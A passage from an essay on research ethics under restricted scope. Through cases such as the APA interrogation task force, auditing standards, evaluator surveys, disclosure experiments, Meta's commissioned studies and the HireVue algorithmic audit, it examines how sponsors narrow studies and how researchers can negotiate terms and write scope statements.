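Some members left JASON over the war. Dyson recalled that the astrophysicist Ed Salpeter did not want to be associated with a government that was doing such bad things. Dyson had drawn the opposite lesson from serving with RAF Bomber Command in the Second World War: "the worse it was the more I needed to talk to them". He respected those who resigned and thought them sincere. Neither he nor Weinberg mentions the resignations having any effect on the war, though by Dyson's account Salpeter's aim was to stay out of it.

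### The psychologists' task force

Hunt connects Camelot to social scientists' later work in the "War on Terror", which included support for interrogations at Guantánamo Bay and Abu Ghraib. In 2005, after press reports about psychologists at Guantánamo, the American Psychological Association, the main professional body for psychologists in the United States, appointed a task force on psychological ethics and national security.

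The association's board asked the task force whether the existing ethics code gave psychologists enough guidance for this kind of work. It did not ask for an investigation of what psychologists had done, and the members wrote in their report that they made no judgment about events at any site. They were free to conclude that psychologists should stay out of interrogations altogether, but the choice of members made this very unlikely. Of the nine who could vote, six had ties to the military or the intelligence agencies, and some had worked on the activities in question. The sponsor did not need to write down a premise that most of the people it appointed already held, just as the drug companies did not need to forbid research on deaths.

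The task force met for three days in June 2005. It concluded that psychologists could ethically advise interrogators as long as they took no part in torture or other cruel treatment and reported any that they saw, which left the question of how they should take part. The board adopted the report as policy within days, without waiting for the association's governing council. Members with military experience argued that a psychologist who was present could notice when an interrogator was going too far and stop him. This is the usual argument for working from inside, and some psychologists may have done what it describes. But the task force could not test the argument, because it had no mandate to investigate what had happened when psychologists were present.

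Two of the members without military ties came to reject the result. Michael Wessells, who had worked on the psychology of war and peace, resigned in January 2006 because he thought staying would lend legitimacy to the association's failure to speak out against abuse. Jean Maria Arrigo, a social psychologist who studied the ethics of intelligence work, did not block the report at the time, but by 2007 she was attacking it in public. She argued that the way the association had set up the process had largely decided its outcome. She had also kept her records, and she gave outsiders access to the group's emails.

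Neither of them changed the policy quickly. The experience of other professions at the time complicates the case for refusal. In 2006 the American Psychiatric Association said that psychiatrists should not take part directly in interrogations. This kept its own members out, but the Pentagon responded by preferring psychologists, whose professional body allowed the work.

Members of the psychologists' association kept up their pressure, and in 2014 the association hired a lawyer, David Hoffman, to investigate. In his July 2015 report, he concluded that association officials, above all the ethics director, had colluded with Defense Department officials to produce loose guidelines that would restrict the department no more than its own rules already did. He found that they had wanted to please an important employer of psychologists and had avoided learning more about possible abuse. In August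 the association's council voted almost unanimously to bar psychologists from national security interrogations. The Pentagon then cut back their work with detainees at Guantánamo.

Several people whom Hoffman named reject his account. They say that the Defense Department had already adopted rules against abuse by 2005, that Hoffman overlooked or played down the documents showing this, and that matching the association's guidelines to those rules was not sinister. Five of them sued him, his law firm and the association for defamation in 2017. If they are right about the rules, the charge of collusion looks weaker, because officials were copying a strict standard rather than protecting a lax one. The complaint about membership would remain, because a task force drawn mostly from people close to the work was a poor body to decide whether anyone should be doing it.

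### What each choice achieved

Of these choices, Galtung's has the clearest link to a result. He declined, but telling his colleagues what the documents said mattered more, and Urzúa later gave a newspaper the full plan. If Galtung had only declined, Hopper probably would have invited someone else. Arrigo's emails had a similar but slower effect by showing outsiders how the task force had worked. Wessells's resignation publicly signaled that something was wrong, but it gave outsiders less information than Arrigo's records did. The JASON authors had the best access to the decision-makers but left the least evidence of influence. Their report was classified, so outsiders could not use it to put pressure on anyone.

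These cases don't show that a researcher should always get hold of the documents and publish them. They are in the histories because something dramatic happened, while most refusals and acceptances leave no trace. Suppose that 1,000 researchers refuse restricted commissions, and in 10 cases the sponsor drops the project. Another 1,000 accept, and 100 of them quietly persuade the sponsor to change something important. Cancelled projects attract journalists and parliamentary inquiries, so historians may hear of all 10 cancellations but perhaps only 5 of the improvements. Anyone counting famous cases would then conclude that refusing works twice as often as accepting, although in this example accepting works ten times as often. The record can also exaggerate how often accepting works, because advisers' claims that they privately influenced a sponsor are hard to disprove.

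In any case, the circumstances and aims differed too much for a fair comparison. Galtung held an unclassified document, did not depend on the Army for his living, and worked in a country with a free press and a Communist newspaper eager for the story. A JASON member who disclosed a secret report could have gone to prison. Galtung wanted people to know what Camelot was, the physicists wanted to prevent one particular decision, and Wessells wanted to stop lending his name to an association that stayed silent.

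A better test would start from every restricted commission that a group of sponsors offered over several years, rather than from the scandals. Someone would then record who refused, negotiated or accepted, and what the sponsors did next. Even then, researchers who refuse probably receive worse offers than those who accept, so the two groups would not be directly comparable. It would help to find sponsors who made nearly the same offer to several people and received different answers. The sponsors have those records but little reason to release them.

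## What do auditors and programme evaluators do when a client limits the scope?

Galtung and the JASON physicists had to decide for themselves which limits they could accept, but financial auditors have written rules. An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are free from material misstatement, meaning errors big enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on them. Shareholders and lenders depend on that opinion because they can't inspect the books themselves, so the rules have to cover what an auditor does when managers won't let her inspect them.

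The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes international standards, which national regulators can adopt with changes. One of these, ISA 210, covers the terms of an audit. *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 210* (2026), the version issued by Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, requires managers to agree at the start to give the auditor all the information they know to be relevant to the accounts, anything else she requests for the audit, and unrestricted access to the staff she needs to question. If they won't agree, she must refuse the audit unless the law obliges her to do it. ICAEW, a British accountants' institute, warns that auditors occasionally face a difficult decision when managers say they accept these duties but don't seem to mean it.

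Under paragraph 7, if managers write a limit into the proposed terms and the auditor believes it will leave her unable to give any opinion, she may not accept the work as an audit, again unless the law requires it. The paragraph doesn't stop her from doing the same work under another name. Nor does it cover smaller limits that would still let her give an opinion with an exception, though managers who insist on such a limit may struggle to promise unrestricted access.

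Another rule in the same standard is closer to the engineer's problem. When a law dictates the wording of an auditor's report, the auditor must consider whether readers might misunderstand how much assurance she obtained, and whether an added explanation would prevent this. If it would not, she must refuse the audit unless the law compels her to accept. If she is compelled, she may not claim to have followed the standards. An auditor may therefore have to refuse because readers are likely to misunderstand the report, even if every sentence in it would be true.

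### When the limit comes later

Managers may also impose a limit after the auditor has started. They might forbid her to watch staff count the goods in a warehouse or to ask outsiders to confirm an account balance. Under IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, she asks the managers to remove the limit if it seems likely to affect her opinion. If they refuse, she tells the people who oversee them, usually the board of directors, and looks for other evidence. For example, she may be able to work out what is in the warehouse from delivery and sales records. If those records are good enough, she can give her opinion as usual.

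If they are not, her response depends on how much of the accounts the possible errors could affect. Under the standard, an effect is *pervasive* if it spreads beyond particular items, could involve a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concerns disclosures fundamental to understanding them. Suppose a company reports assets of $100 million. If the closed warehouse holds $8 million of goods, the auditor would probably give a qualified opinion, which states that the accounts are fair "except for the possible effects" of what she could not check. If it holds $60 million, she should withdraw. If she can't, perhaps because she was appointed by law to audit a public body, she disclaims an opinion, which means she states that she gives none. She may also disclaim if she has nearly finished the audit, and withdraw afterwards. Before withdrawing, she must tell the board about any misstatements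 she found that would have changed her opinion, and she may have to inform regulators or the owners.

The IAASB requires an auditor who qualifies her opinion to put it under the heading "Qualified Opinion" and explain why she lacked evidence. She may not introduce the exception with "subject to", which the board considers too weak. An auditor who disclaims an opinion must write that the company engaged her to audit the accounts, not that she audited them. She normally may not add a clean opinion on one part of the accounts, or a list of the most important matters she examined, because either could make the rest look more credible than it is.

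Evidence may be missing because managers restricted access to it or because, for example, a fire destroyed the records. The auditor has to qualify or disclaim her opinion in both cases, because her readers know equally little. If managers imposed the limit, she also has to consider whether they are hiding fraud and whether she should continue the audit.

The engineer's contract would fail these tests if she had to give an opinion on safety. About 96% of the risk at the riverside comes from years in which maintenance lapses, so leaving those years out has a pervasive effect. An auditor in her place could not accept the job as a safety assessment but could still compare the cost of building on each site.

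### Narrow work under another name

Accountants offer a separate service, the **agreed-upon procedures engagement**, for clients who want only particular checks. The client and the accountant agree on a list of checks, and the accountant carries them out and reports what she found. IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* applies to engagements with terms agreed since January 2022. The IAASB says regulators, funding bodies and creditors ask for these reports, for instance to support a loan or grant application.

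Suppose a charity asks an accountant to compare 50 invoices with its bank records, and she reports that 48 match. She doesn't say whether the charity spent its grant properly. IAASB's *Draft ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2018) explained that this kind of work is not an audit and does not involve gathering evidence for an opinion or conclusion "in any form".

The client also takes on some responsibility. According to the International Federation of Accountants' *Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements* (2020), the client must acknowledge that the checks are appropriate for their purpose. AuditAssistant's summary of New Zealand's version of the standard adds that the accountant must be able to describe the checks and findings objectively, in terms that are clear, not misleading and not open to varying interpretations.

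The engineer could similarly report the cost of each site and her wind measurements there, without calling either site better. The city would have to acknowledge in writing that these checks were appropriate for choosing a site, and an official who knew there was no money for filters might hesitate to sign. Narrow work can be legitimate if its title and conclusions are equally narrow.

Many commissions don't fit this model because the sponsor wants a judgement. An evaluator can report as a finding that 28 of 40 staff now share files every week, but the claim that case management has improved is a conclusion. Readers may also miss the difference and take an engineer's signature on a list of measurements as reassurance about safety.

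### Pressure on evaluators

Programme evaluators, who judge whether public programmes work, have no equivalent of paragraph 7. The American Evaluation Association's guiding principles leave much more to individual judgement. Surveys of the association's members give some idea of how often clients put that judgement under pressure.

Morris and Cohn (1993), in *Program Evaluators and Ethical Challenges*, asked a random sample of members about ethical problems in their work. By far the most common arose when evaluators reported their findings, but members also often described conflicts over contracts. The International Program for Development Evaluation Training adapted its entry on "off-limits" questions from this survey. Mason's *Navigating Ethical Challenges* reports that 65% of the members surveyed had met an ethical problem. That figure covers problems of every kind, so it doesn't show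 how often clients rule out questions. The survey may also have missed some exclusions, because it relied on evaluators to decide what counted as an ethical problem. David Chavis, for example, might not count the associate director's refusal to let him question families as one.

In *You Want Me to Do WHAT?*, Morris and Clark (2013) report an anonymous survey about pressure to misrepresent findings, sent to a random sample of more than 2,500 evaluators. Of the 37% who replied, 42% had met such pressure from an important stakeholder, and 70% of that group had met it more than once. The stakeholder usually wanted the results to look better than the evaluator thought they were. In nearly 40% of the episodes, the evaluator believed the stakeholder knew this was misrepresentation.

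The low response rate makes the survey's estimate very uncertain. The true figure for the whole sample could range from 15.5%, if none of the members who didn't reply had ever met such pressure, to 78.5%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but evaluators who had met such pressure may have been more willing to reply.

Respondents thought the pressure had led to misrepresentation in only 16% of episodes. They were partly judging their own conduct, but a British study had a similar result. Times Higher Education's *Government-commissioned researchers 'leaned on'* reports that researchers at the London School of Economics found numerous attempts by government to influence the research it commissioned, but little systematic effect on the conclusions. Social Science Space (2016) describes studies from four countries, all of which found that attempts to influence the work come most often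 from the person who hires the evaluator.

Evaluators may be better at resisting pressure to change their findings than at resisting limits on scope. Mason describes a young evaluator who won a contract in 2010 to assess a peace-building project in East Timor. The $3,000 budget, which had to cover flights, lodging and the evaluator's pay, was too small for a representative set of interviews, and some project staff discouraged the evaluator from talking to people the staff had not chosen. The evaluator carried on and acknowledged these limits in the report, but did not think this was enough. When the project manager later demanded a rewrite that played down the bad results, the evaluator consulted a senior colleague and refused most of the changes.

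The second demand was easier to recognise as wrong, and by then the evaluator had findings to defend. The small budget had limited the evidence before the work began, when the evaluator most wanted the job. The evaluator was also too embarrassed to ask for advice about the budget. Anyone who wants to resist a limit on scope therefore needs to do so early.

### The families in the child protection case

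In *The Entry/Contracting Stage*, Karen Kirkhart would probably turn down the evaluation that leaves out the families, and Chavis would accept it. But Chavis agrees with her that an evaluator who considers the families' views crucial to an adequate study, and can't persuade the client to include them, is ethically bound to refuse. He doesn't consider those views crucial to a study of how agencies work together.

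Kirkhart's advice on negotiating is useful even to an evaluator who ends up accepting the commission. She would begin by asking the associate director what the past two years of the project had been like, and listen for any mention of the families before bringing them up again herself. The complaint that families produce a "laundry list" of grievances suggests that someone has surveyed them before, and Kirkhart would want to know what happened. She would also ask what decision the evaluation is meant to inform, and look for allies among the leaders of the other agencies or on a citizens' review board. Then she would explain which questions the staff could answer alone, which needed the families, and what nobody could conclude without them. She would add that incomplete data put the associate director herself at risk of making a bad decision.

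Kirkhart rules out agreeing to the restriction and then quietly trying to include the families later. She is also suspicious of her own motives. She admits she dislikes the associate director, and asks whether she might be further burdening struggling families to serve her own agenda.

Chavis would put off the question of the families until he went through the findings with the associate director, at a meeting his contracts generally require. But by then he would have done the work and have little left to bargain with. Michael Morris, who edited the case, asks what difference it would make if the associate director argued that a study of families would be more valuable after a study of the staff. An evaluator could find out whether she meant it by asking her to put the family study into the contract, with a date and a budget.

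Morris doesn't say whether Kirkhart or Chavis is right. He asks whether the case illustrates the sociologist Peter Rossi's complaint that professional standards can be so abstract that members can claim to follow them whatever they do. It probably does, since Kirkhart and Chavis cite the same principles and reach opposite decisions. Such loose principles also make it easier to commit two mistakes that E. R. House identified and the International Program for Development Evaluation Training lists. *Clientism* is the belief that doing whatever the client wants is ethical, and *contractualism* is the belief that an evaluator must follow the contract even if this harms the public. Chavis avoids both by recognising ethical and technical limits, but a less careful evaluator could use his language about clients' rights to excuse either.

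In Morris's second case, a school system has begun to teach intelligent design, the claim that living things show signs of deliberate design, alongside evolution in science lessons. The superintendent asks the system's own evaluator to take this teaching as given and study its effect on students. The evaluator thinks the subject has no place in science lessons and worries that studying its effects will make it look legitimate.

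The case for accepting is stronger here than it was for Project Camelot, because the study could produce results that count against the policy. The superintendent wants to know how the lessons affect students' knowledge of evolution and of scientific inquiry. If the lessons leave students understanding either one less well, the elected school board will have evidence for dropping them, even though nobody asked the evaluator whether the lessons should be taught.

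### Terms to negotiate before starting

A researcher has the most bargaining power before she signs, while the sponsor still needs her agreement. The auditors' rules and the evaluators' experience suggest five terms to ask for.

When managers limit an audit's scope, the auditor can ask the board to widen it. The engineer's contract could likewise let her write to the council's finance committee if she comes to think the filters' upkeep would change the ranking, and it could require the committee to answer within three weeks. It could also reserve part of the budget for the extra work, so that the committee can't refuse merely because the money has run out.

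The *Presidential Address* of an American public policy association warns that contracts with companies and government agencies can restrict researchers' right to publish their work. The UK Evaluation Society's guidelines (2003) suggest a better default, under which final reports are normally public and the reasons for any exception are recorded. The contract should set a publication date that doesn't depend on the results, though the sponsor can still see a draft. *How to Manage Pressure to Change Reports* (2019) accepts that nobody should ask evaluators to distort their findings, but argues that evaluators should be open to criticism like anyone else. The sponsor should therefore have time to point out errors, but the researcher should decide what to change.

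The researcher and the sponsor should agree on the scope statement before either knows the results. The statement should have its own heading, appear in the summary, and be as blunt as an auditor's. "The city did not allow me to examine the upkeep of the filters, so I give no opinion on whether either site is safe" is much better than "Subject to normal maintenance, the riverside is preferable". Readers may still ignore such statements.

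Evaluators in Morris and Cohn's survey often reported that stakeholders misinterpreted or misused results. The engineer should be able to see any press release that cites her figures before the city issues it, and to publish a correction without the city's permission. The contract also has to exempt corrections from any confidentiality clause, because otherwise she can complain only to the officials who wrote the press release.

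Kirkhart would negotiate terms on which either side could end the contract. ISA 210 forbids an auditor to accept a change of terms without reasonable justification. If her client won't let her continue on the original terms, she must withdraw where the law allows it and find out whether she has to report the circumstances to anyone. Researchers need similar protection because clients do change their minds. The Australian Evaluation Society's *Evaluation Ethics and Quality* lists unilateral changes to the terms of reference, midway through a study or when the evaluator reports, as a problem evaluators face. The engineer's contract should pay her for the work she has done before leaving and let her say publicly why she left.

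A sponsor with an innocent reason for narrowing a study loses little by letting the report mention the restriction, so a refusal should worry the researcher. Bidders in a competitive tender may not be able to negotiate any of these terms, but they can still ask, as a point of clarification, whether the contract allows them to publish a list of what it excludes.

### Where the comparison with auditing fails

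A researcher who asks for such terms is in a weaker position than an auditor. The law requires many companies to have an audit, and Irish company law backs the auditor's demand for information. A company that restricts one auditor can't easily hire another, because the next one has to follow the same rules. This means that p, the chance in the replacement argument that the sponsor finds a substitute, is low. The city, by contrast, may not need an engineer's report at all, and if it wants one, a less careful consultancy may accept the terms the engineer refused. Laws that require audits of AI systems could give some evaluators more of the auditor's bargaining power.

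Auditors also know what a complete audit involves. A company prepares its accounts under recognised rules, and the auditor answers a standard question about them, so she can work out whether a closed warehouse prevents her from answering it. Nobody has a comparable list of what every study of an incinerator or a child protection project must cover, so Kirkhart and Chavis cannot look up whether the families must be included.

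Even a complete audit answers a limited question. A company that sells a dangerous drug can still receive a clean opinion, because the auditor is judging its accounts. The rules stop managers from withholding the evidence an auditor needs to answer the standard question, but they are little help to a researcher whose sponsor has chosen the wrong question. An auditor of the city's accounts could insist on seeing what the city spends on filters, but would have no reason to ask whether it needs an incinerator.

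## Is it enough to disclose what was left out?

An auditor who could not check the warehouse says so in her report and leaves her readers to act on it. Whether disclosure protects anyone therefore depends on what readers do when they learn that something is missing. According to one reassuring economic theory, sensible readers assume the worst about anything a sponsor withholds, so the sponsor gains nothing by withholding it.

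### Why silence should not pay

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, in papers cited in a VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure. The argument works by elimination. Suppose an inspector scores 50 cities on how well they maintain their incinerators' filters, from 1 (neglected) to 5 (always maintained), and ten cities get each score. A city can publish its score or keep it secret, but it can't forge one. Every city wants residents to think its score is high.

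If no city publishes, residents can only assume the average, which is 3, so cities with a 4 or a 5 gain by publishing. The remaining cities have scores of 1, 2 or 3, and residents who realise this assume a 2, so the cities with a 3 publish. The average of the rest is then 1.5, so the cities with a 2 publish as well. Only the cities with a 1 don't publish, and residents can infer their score from that.

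The argument needs residents to know that a score exists and that the city chose to hide it. Councillors who never saw the engineer's contract have no silence to interpret. It also needs every city to have a score. Add 50 cities that have never kept records, and suppose their true average is also 3. A silent city may now be hiding a bad score or may simply have none. If the cities with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, the average of all the silent cities is

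(50 × 3 + 20 × 1.5) / 70 = 2.57

A city that scores a 3 still publishes its score, but one that scores a 2 no longer has a reason to, and the worst cities pass for better than the average city with a bad score. Residents aren't making a mistake, because they can't tell a city that knows its filters are neglected from one that has never checked. A sponsor can get this kind of cover by ruling out a question. A city with terrible records can order its engineer not to look, and then appear to know as little as she does.

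People also reason less well than the theory requires. In Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), participants played a simple game in which senders held private information and chose whether to disclose it to receivers, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. The researchers also asked both sides what they believed. How much senders withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were right on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback.

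If residents are a little less sceptical than they should be, low-scoring cities benefit from withholding their scores. If residents of the original 50 cities assume that an undisclosed score is a 2.5, the cities with a 1 or a 2 withhold theirs. Those scores average 1.5, so residents overrate these cities by one point on average.

People who keep finding out what silence concealed can learn to distrust it, but readers of commissioned research may get little of this feedback. A councillor may vote on only one incinerator in her career, and its filters may not fail until she has left office. Officials who commission reports every year probably get more practice at predicting how readers will react than readers get at seeing through officials. The column in VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". A scope statement gives a report's readers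 this help, if they respond to it sensibly.

### Experiments on disclosed conflicts of interest

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) studies what happens when an adviser has a conflict of interest and the person she advises knows about it. Cain describes the experiment at length in his dissertation. The researchers recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and asked some of them to estimate the value of the coins in six jars, which held between $10 and $27. These estimators saw each jar from about three feet away for about ten seconds, and earned more for closer estimates. Other students acted as advisers, examining the jars closely and writing suggestions for the estimators.

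Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high. Some of the estimators whose advisers gained from high guesses were shown, in large bold type under the suggestion, what the adviser's pay depended on. The rest were not told. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| What advisers' pay rewarded | Average advice | Average estimate | Average error of the estimate |
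|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers overstated their private estimates by $3.32 when their conflict was secret and by $7.10 when it was disclosed. Cain and his colleagues give two possible reasons. An adviser who expects the estimator to discount her advice may exaggerate to compensate, and she may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

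Estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough. Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4.00 but widened the gap between suggestion and estimate by only about $2.50, and that widening was not statistically significant. Estimators also earned less with disclosure, $1.25 a round instead of $1.59, although that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

The experiment was flawed because the students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed an estimator towards the truth. This is why estimators did about as well with secretly biased advisers as with honest ones. Cain therefore also measured the estimators' errors against what the unbiased advisers privately thought the jars were worth. On that measure, disclosure increased the average error from $4.52 to $6.20. A second study, about local house prices, gave participants much better information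 to judge by, and disclosure had similar effects on what they earned.

Cain also describes an experiment that he and Moore had not yet written up. They showed 112 students suggested answers 50% above or below the true ones, then asked them questions such as how many people live in the United States. Some students read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, and others that it came from someone who wanted them to answer too low. A third group read that the suggestion was random, and a fourth read a vague warning that its source might have been trying to influence them. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, but the warnings had no significant effect. A councillor who reads "0.1%" next to a warning about filters may likewise still think of a number close to 0.1%.

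Doctors seem to take disclosure more seriously, at least sometimes. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, gave doctors summaries of trials of three invented drugs. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) explains that the 269 participants were internists who knew that the trials weren't real and that the study was about funding. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and what the summary disclosed about its funding. Doctors had more confidence in the better trials. But whatever a trial's quality, they thought it less rigorous and were less willing to act on it if a drug company had paid for it.

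According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard, this worried the researchers, who thought that a trial's methods should matter more than its funder. But the doctors had a point, because a summary of a well-run trial doesn't reveal which comparisons the company chose not to make. Readers can therefore learn something from the funder's name that they can't learn from the methods, though not how much to discount the results.

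Other trials have not found the same reaction. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a study of Dutch psychiatrists, compared 206 ratings of a summary that disclosed industry funding with 187 ratings of one that didn't. Credibility averaged 4.64 with the disclosure and 4.76 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence that such statements had a large effect on general practitioners' confidence in a trial's conclusions. Kesselheim's participants knew what the researchers were looking for, which may have made them unusually alert to the funding.

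Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory experiments have had mixed results on whether disclosure works. They argue that the experiments with encouraging results often make it unrealistically clear that the person disclosing is lying on purpose, whereas a biased doctor usually isn't lying on purpose.

All these experiments concern conflicts of interest. None tested how readers respond when they learn that a sponsor ruled out a question, so applying the results to exclusions is an inference. Readers may do better with exclusions, because a researcher can sometimes tell them how much the missing question matters. The students with the coin jars knew that the advice was probably too high but had to guess by how much, while an engineer can tell councillors that the risk is 20% in a year without maintenance. But if disclosure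 relieves guilt, a researcher who has put an honest paragraph about limits on page 40 may feel free to write a bolder summary on page 1.

### Meta's assessment in India

In late 2019 Meta, the owner of Facebook, commissioned the law firm Foley Hoag to study human rights risks on its platforms in India. Access Now, a digital rights group, reports that 40 campaigners, academics and journalists gave interviews for the study. Meta kept the full assessment secret, but in July 2022 it included a four-page summary in a longer human rights report.

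According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, Meta told readers that Foley Hoag had noted the potential for "salient human rights risks", including the advocacy of hatred that incites violence, but that its assessment had not probed "accusations of bias in content moderation". Human Rights Watch (2022) considered that a key allegation. Facebook is accused of failing to apply its hate speech rules to people affiliated with India's ruling party, even when its own staff flagged them.

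Like the filters, the exclusion mattered because the harm hateful posts cause depends partly on whether moderators remove them. A reader who doesn't know whether moderators spare the ruling party's supporters can't judge the risk to the people those supporters attack. Meta disclosed the gap in the summary itself, where journalists quickly found it. But Human Rights Watch points out that Meta did not explain why Foley Hoag had left out such a critical issue. The one-sentence disclosure also leaves unclear whether Meta or the law firm made the decision. Readers should be much more suspicious if Meta imposed the limit to avoid an embarrassing finding than if Foley Hoag lacked the data to study bias properly.

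Readers could not settle this by checking Foley Hoag's own text, because the public had only Meta's summary of it. More than 20 rights groups asked Meta to release the text after reports that the company might have narrowed the scope or weakened the findings. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook accused of whitewashing long awaited human rights report on India*, Meta listed the areas in which the firm had made recommendations, including content moderation, but not the recommendations themselves. It then gave seven paragraphs to measures it was already taking. ARTICLE 19's *Meta* quotes the company's disclaimer that publishing the summary did not mean it accepted any of Foley Hoag's findings or methods.

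A company may have good reasons to withhold parts of such a report, such as protecting people who gave interviews. ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, accepts that security can be a problem but thinks Meta should commission assessments that it can safely publish in full. Names and places could go in an annex, and explaining why the study ignored bias would not endanger anyone.

### The 2020 election studies

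Meta allowed much more openness in its next large project with outsiders. For the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta's researchers on experiments that changed what people saw on Facebook and Instagram. Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram* describes how, after initial meetings with the company, the team chose four topics: polarisation, participation, knowledge and misperceptions, and trust in democratic institutions. The team registered more than a dozen studies in advance, which made it harder to drop an unwelcome result unnoticed. The first papers came out in July 2023.

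Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) said that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence" and that Meta had not paid them. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison served as the project's observer throughout and published a commentary in *Science* alongside the papers. *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, a Tech Policy Press interview, quotes him calling the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path breaking". Yet he thought the project should not be a model for others, because the researchers had "independence by permission from Meta".

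Wagner's reasons concerned scope. The academics had the final say over their conclusions, but Meta held all the data and provided only certain kinds, according to press coverage collected in University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Facebook's Algorithm Is 'Influential' but Doesn't Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say*. The university also quotes Wagner as writing that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers".

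In the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, he gives the example of Meta's researchers, who expected the experiments on users' feeds to show no big effects and pushed to finish those papers first. He thought this could be read as an attempt to make the first headlines reassuring. If that reading is right, Meta only had to get the comfortable questions answered first, while the press was paying attention, and did not need to exclude any question permanently.

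Meta's public account of the results went further than the academics liked. Nick Clegg, a senior executive, wrote that the experiments added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization", meaning hostility between supporters of different parties. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* reports that scholars who had produced the studies disagreed with the company's account. Clegg worded his claim carefully, and the word "alone" makes it hard to dispute. But an experiment that changes some people's feeds for a few weeks can't show what years of the same feed did to everyone, or what would happen if the whole country's feed changed at once, so a reader who takes his claim as a verdict on Facebook makes the same mistake as the councillor.

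The disclosure here was much better than in India, because someone other than the sponsor wrote it and published it next to the results. Some of it also appeared with later papers. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, which found no detectable effects when researchers removed political adverts for six weeks, names the collaboration with Meta on its abstract page. But in its announcement, the company said that the academics were independent without saying on what terms, which readers had to find in *Science*.

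### The HireVue audit

HireVue sells software that scores job candidates from recorded video interviews and games. In 2020 it hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the writer Cathy O'Neil, to examine the software for bias. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) states on its first page that this "was not a comprehensive audit". ORCAA looked only at ready-made assessments for candidates early in their careers, and left out the ones HireVue builds for particular employers. It warned that the case it studied was "not necessarily common or representative" of the company's business.

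ORCAA also disclosed a less obvious limit. It checked whether the software's scores matched those that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, but not whether people with high scores do the job better. If human reviewers undervalue a certain kind of candidate, software that accurately copies their scores passes ORCAA's check and still rejects good applicants. On the last pages, ORCAA adds that it accepted HireVue's assurances about which improvements the company had made, without verifying them.

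ORCAA's headline finding, that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", is hard to reconcile with this caution. ORCAA explains in the same report that HireVue often has no data on candidates' disability or religion, so the company could consider these only when a customer supplied the information. A blind applicant who reads the headline finding has no reason to suspect that nobody may have tested how the software affects blind people. ORCAA ended by praising HireVue for volunteering and called the audit evidence that the company cares about fairness, which the audit hadn't set out to investigate.

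The public then had to go through HireVue to read the report. Appel (2021), in *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live*, sent readers to the company, and VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* found that they had to accept a legal agreement before they could open the eight-page document. HireVue announced the results in *Industry leadership*, together with its decision to stop using visual analysis in new assessments. ORCAA noted that the company had begun to phase out visual analysis before the audit, so a reader who saw the two announcements together could easily have given the audit too much credit for the change.

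Critics thought HireVue had oversold the result. *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable* (Low, 2021) reposts an article in which the policy researcher Alex Engler wrote that the company cited an audit that "supposedly exonerated its algorithms from bias". *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (The Markup, 2021) quotes Liz O'Sullivan, who co-founded a firm that monitors AI for bias, complaining that HireVue had turned thoughtful work into "marketing collateral". HireVue replied that it had worked with ORCAA to choose "a representative use case" that overlapped substantially with what most candidates go through. This is close to the opposite of the warning in ORCAA's report. The overlap may be real, but a reader who relied on HireVue's reply would have been wrong about what ORCAA claimed.

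The audit still did some good. It led HireVue to discover that its system was flagging more videos from some ethnic groups than from others for human review, mainly because of very short answers, and the company changed how it scored such answers. ORCAA's scope statement was the most candid in these three cases. The statement failed to reach people because the summary finding didn't include it, the sponsor controlled access to it, and nothing obliged the sponsor to repeat it.

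### What a scope statement should contain

A scope statement should name each exclusion specifically. "Some matters fell outside our terms of reference" is as vague as the warning that made no difference to Cain and Moore's students. A councillor who reads that the study excluded the filters' upkeep knows what to ask about.

The disclosure statement should identify who imposed each exclusion. Readers may expect a researcher who ran out of time to finish the work later, but if the sponsor forbade the question, they should wonder what the sponsor already knows. The statement should therefore record whether the sponsor has the missing information. Without that, residents in the example could not tell whether their city was hiding a bad score or had no score.

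The researcher should give the reason for each exclusion. She often can't verify it, so she should attribute it to whoever offered it. "Officials told me that another department is reviewing maintenance" is honest even if the officials are lying, and a journalist can call the other department to check. If the sponsor gave no reason, she should say so.

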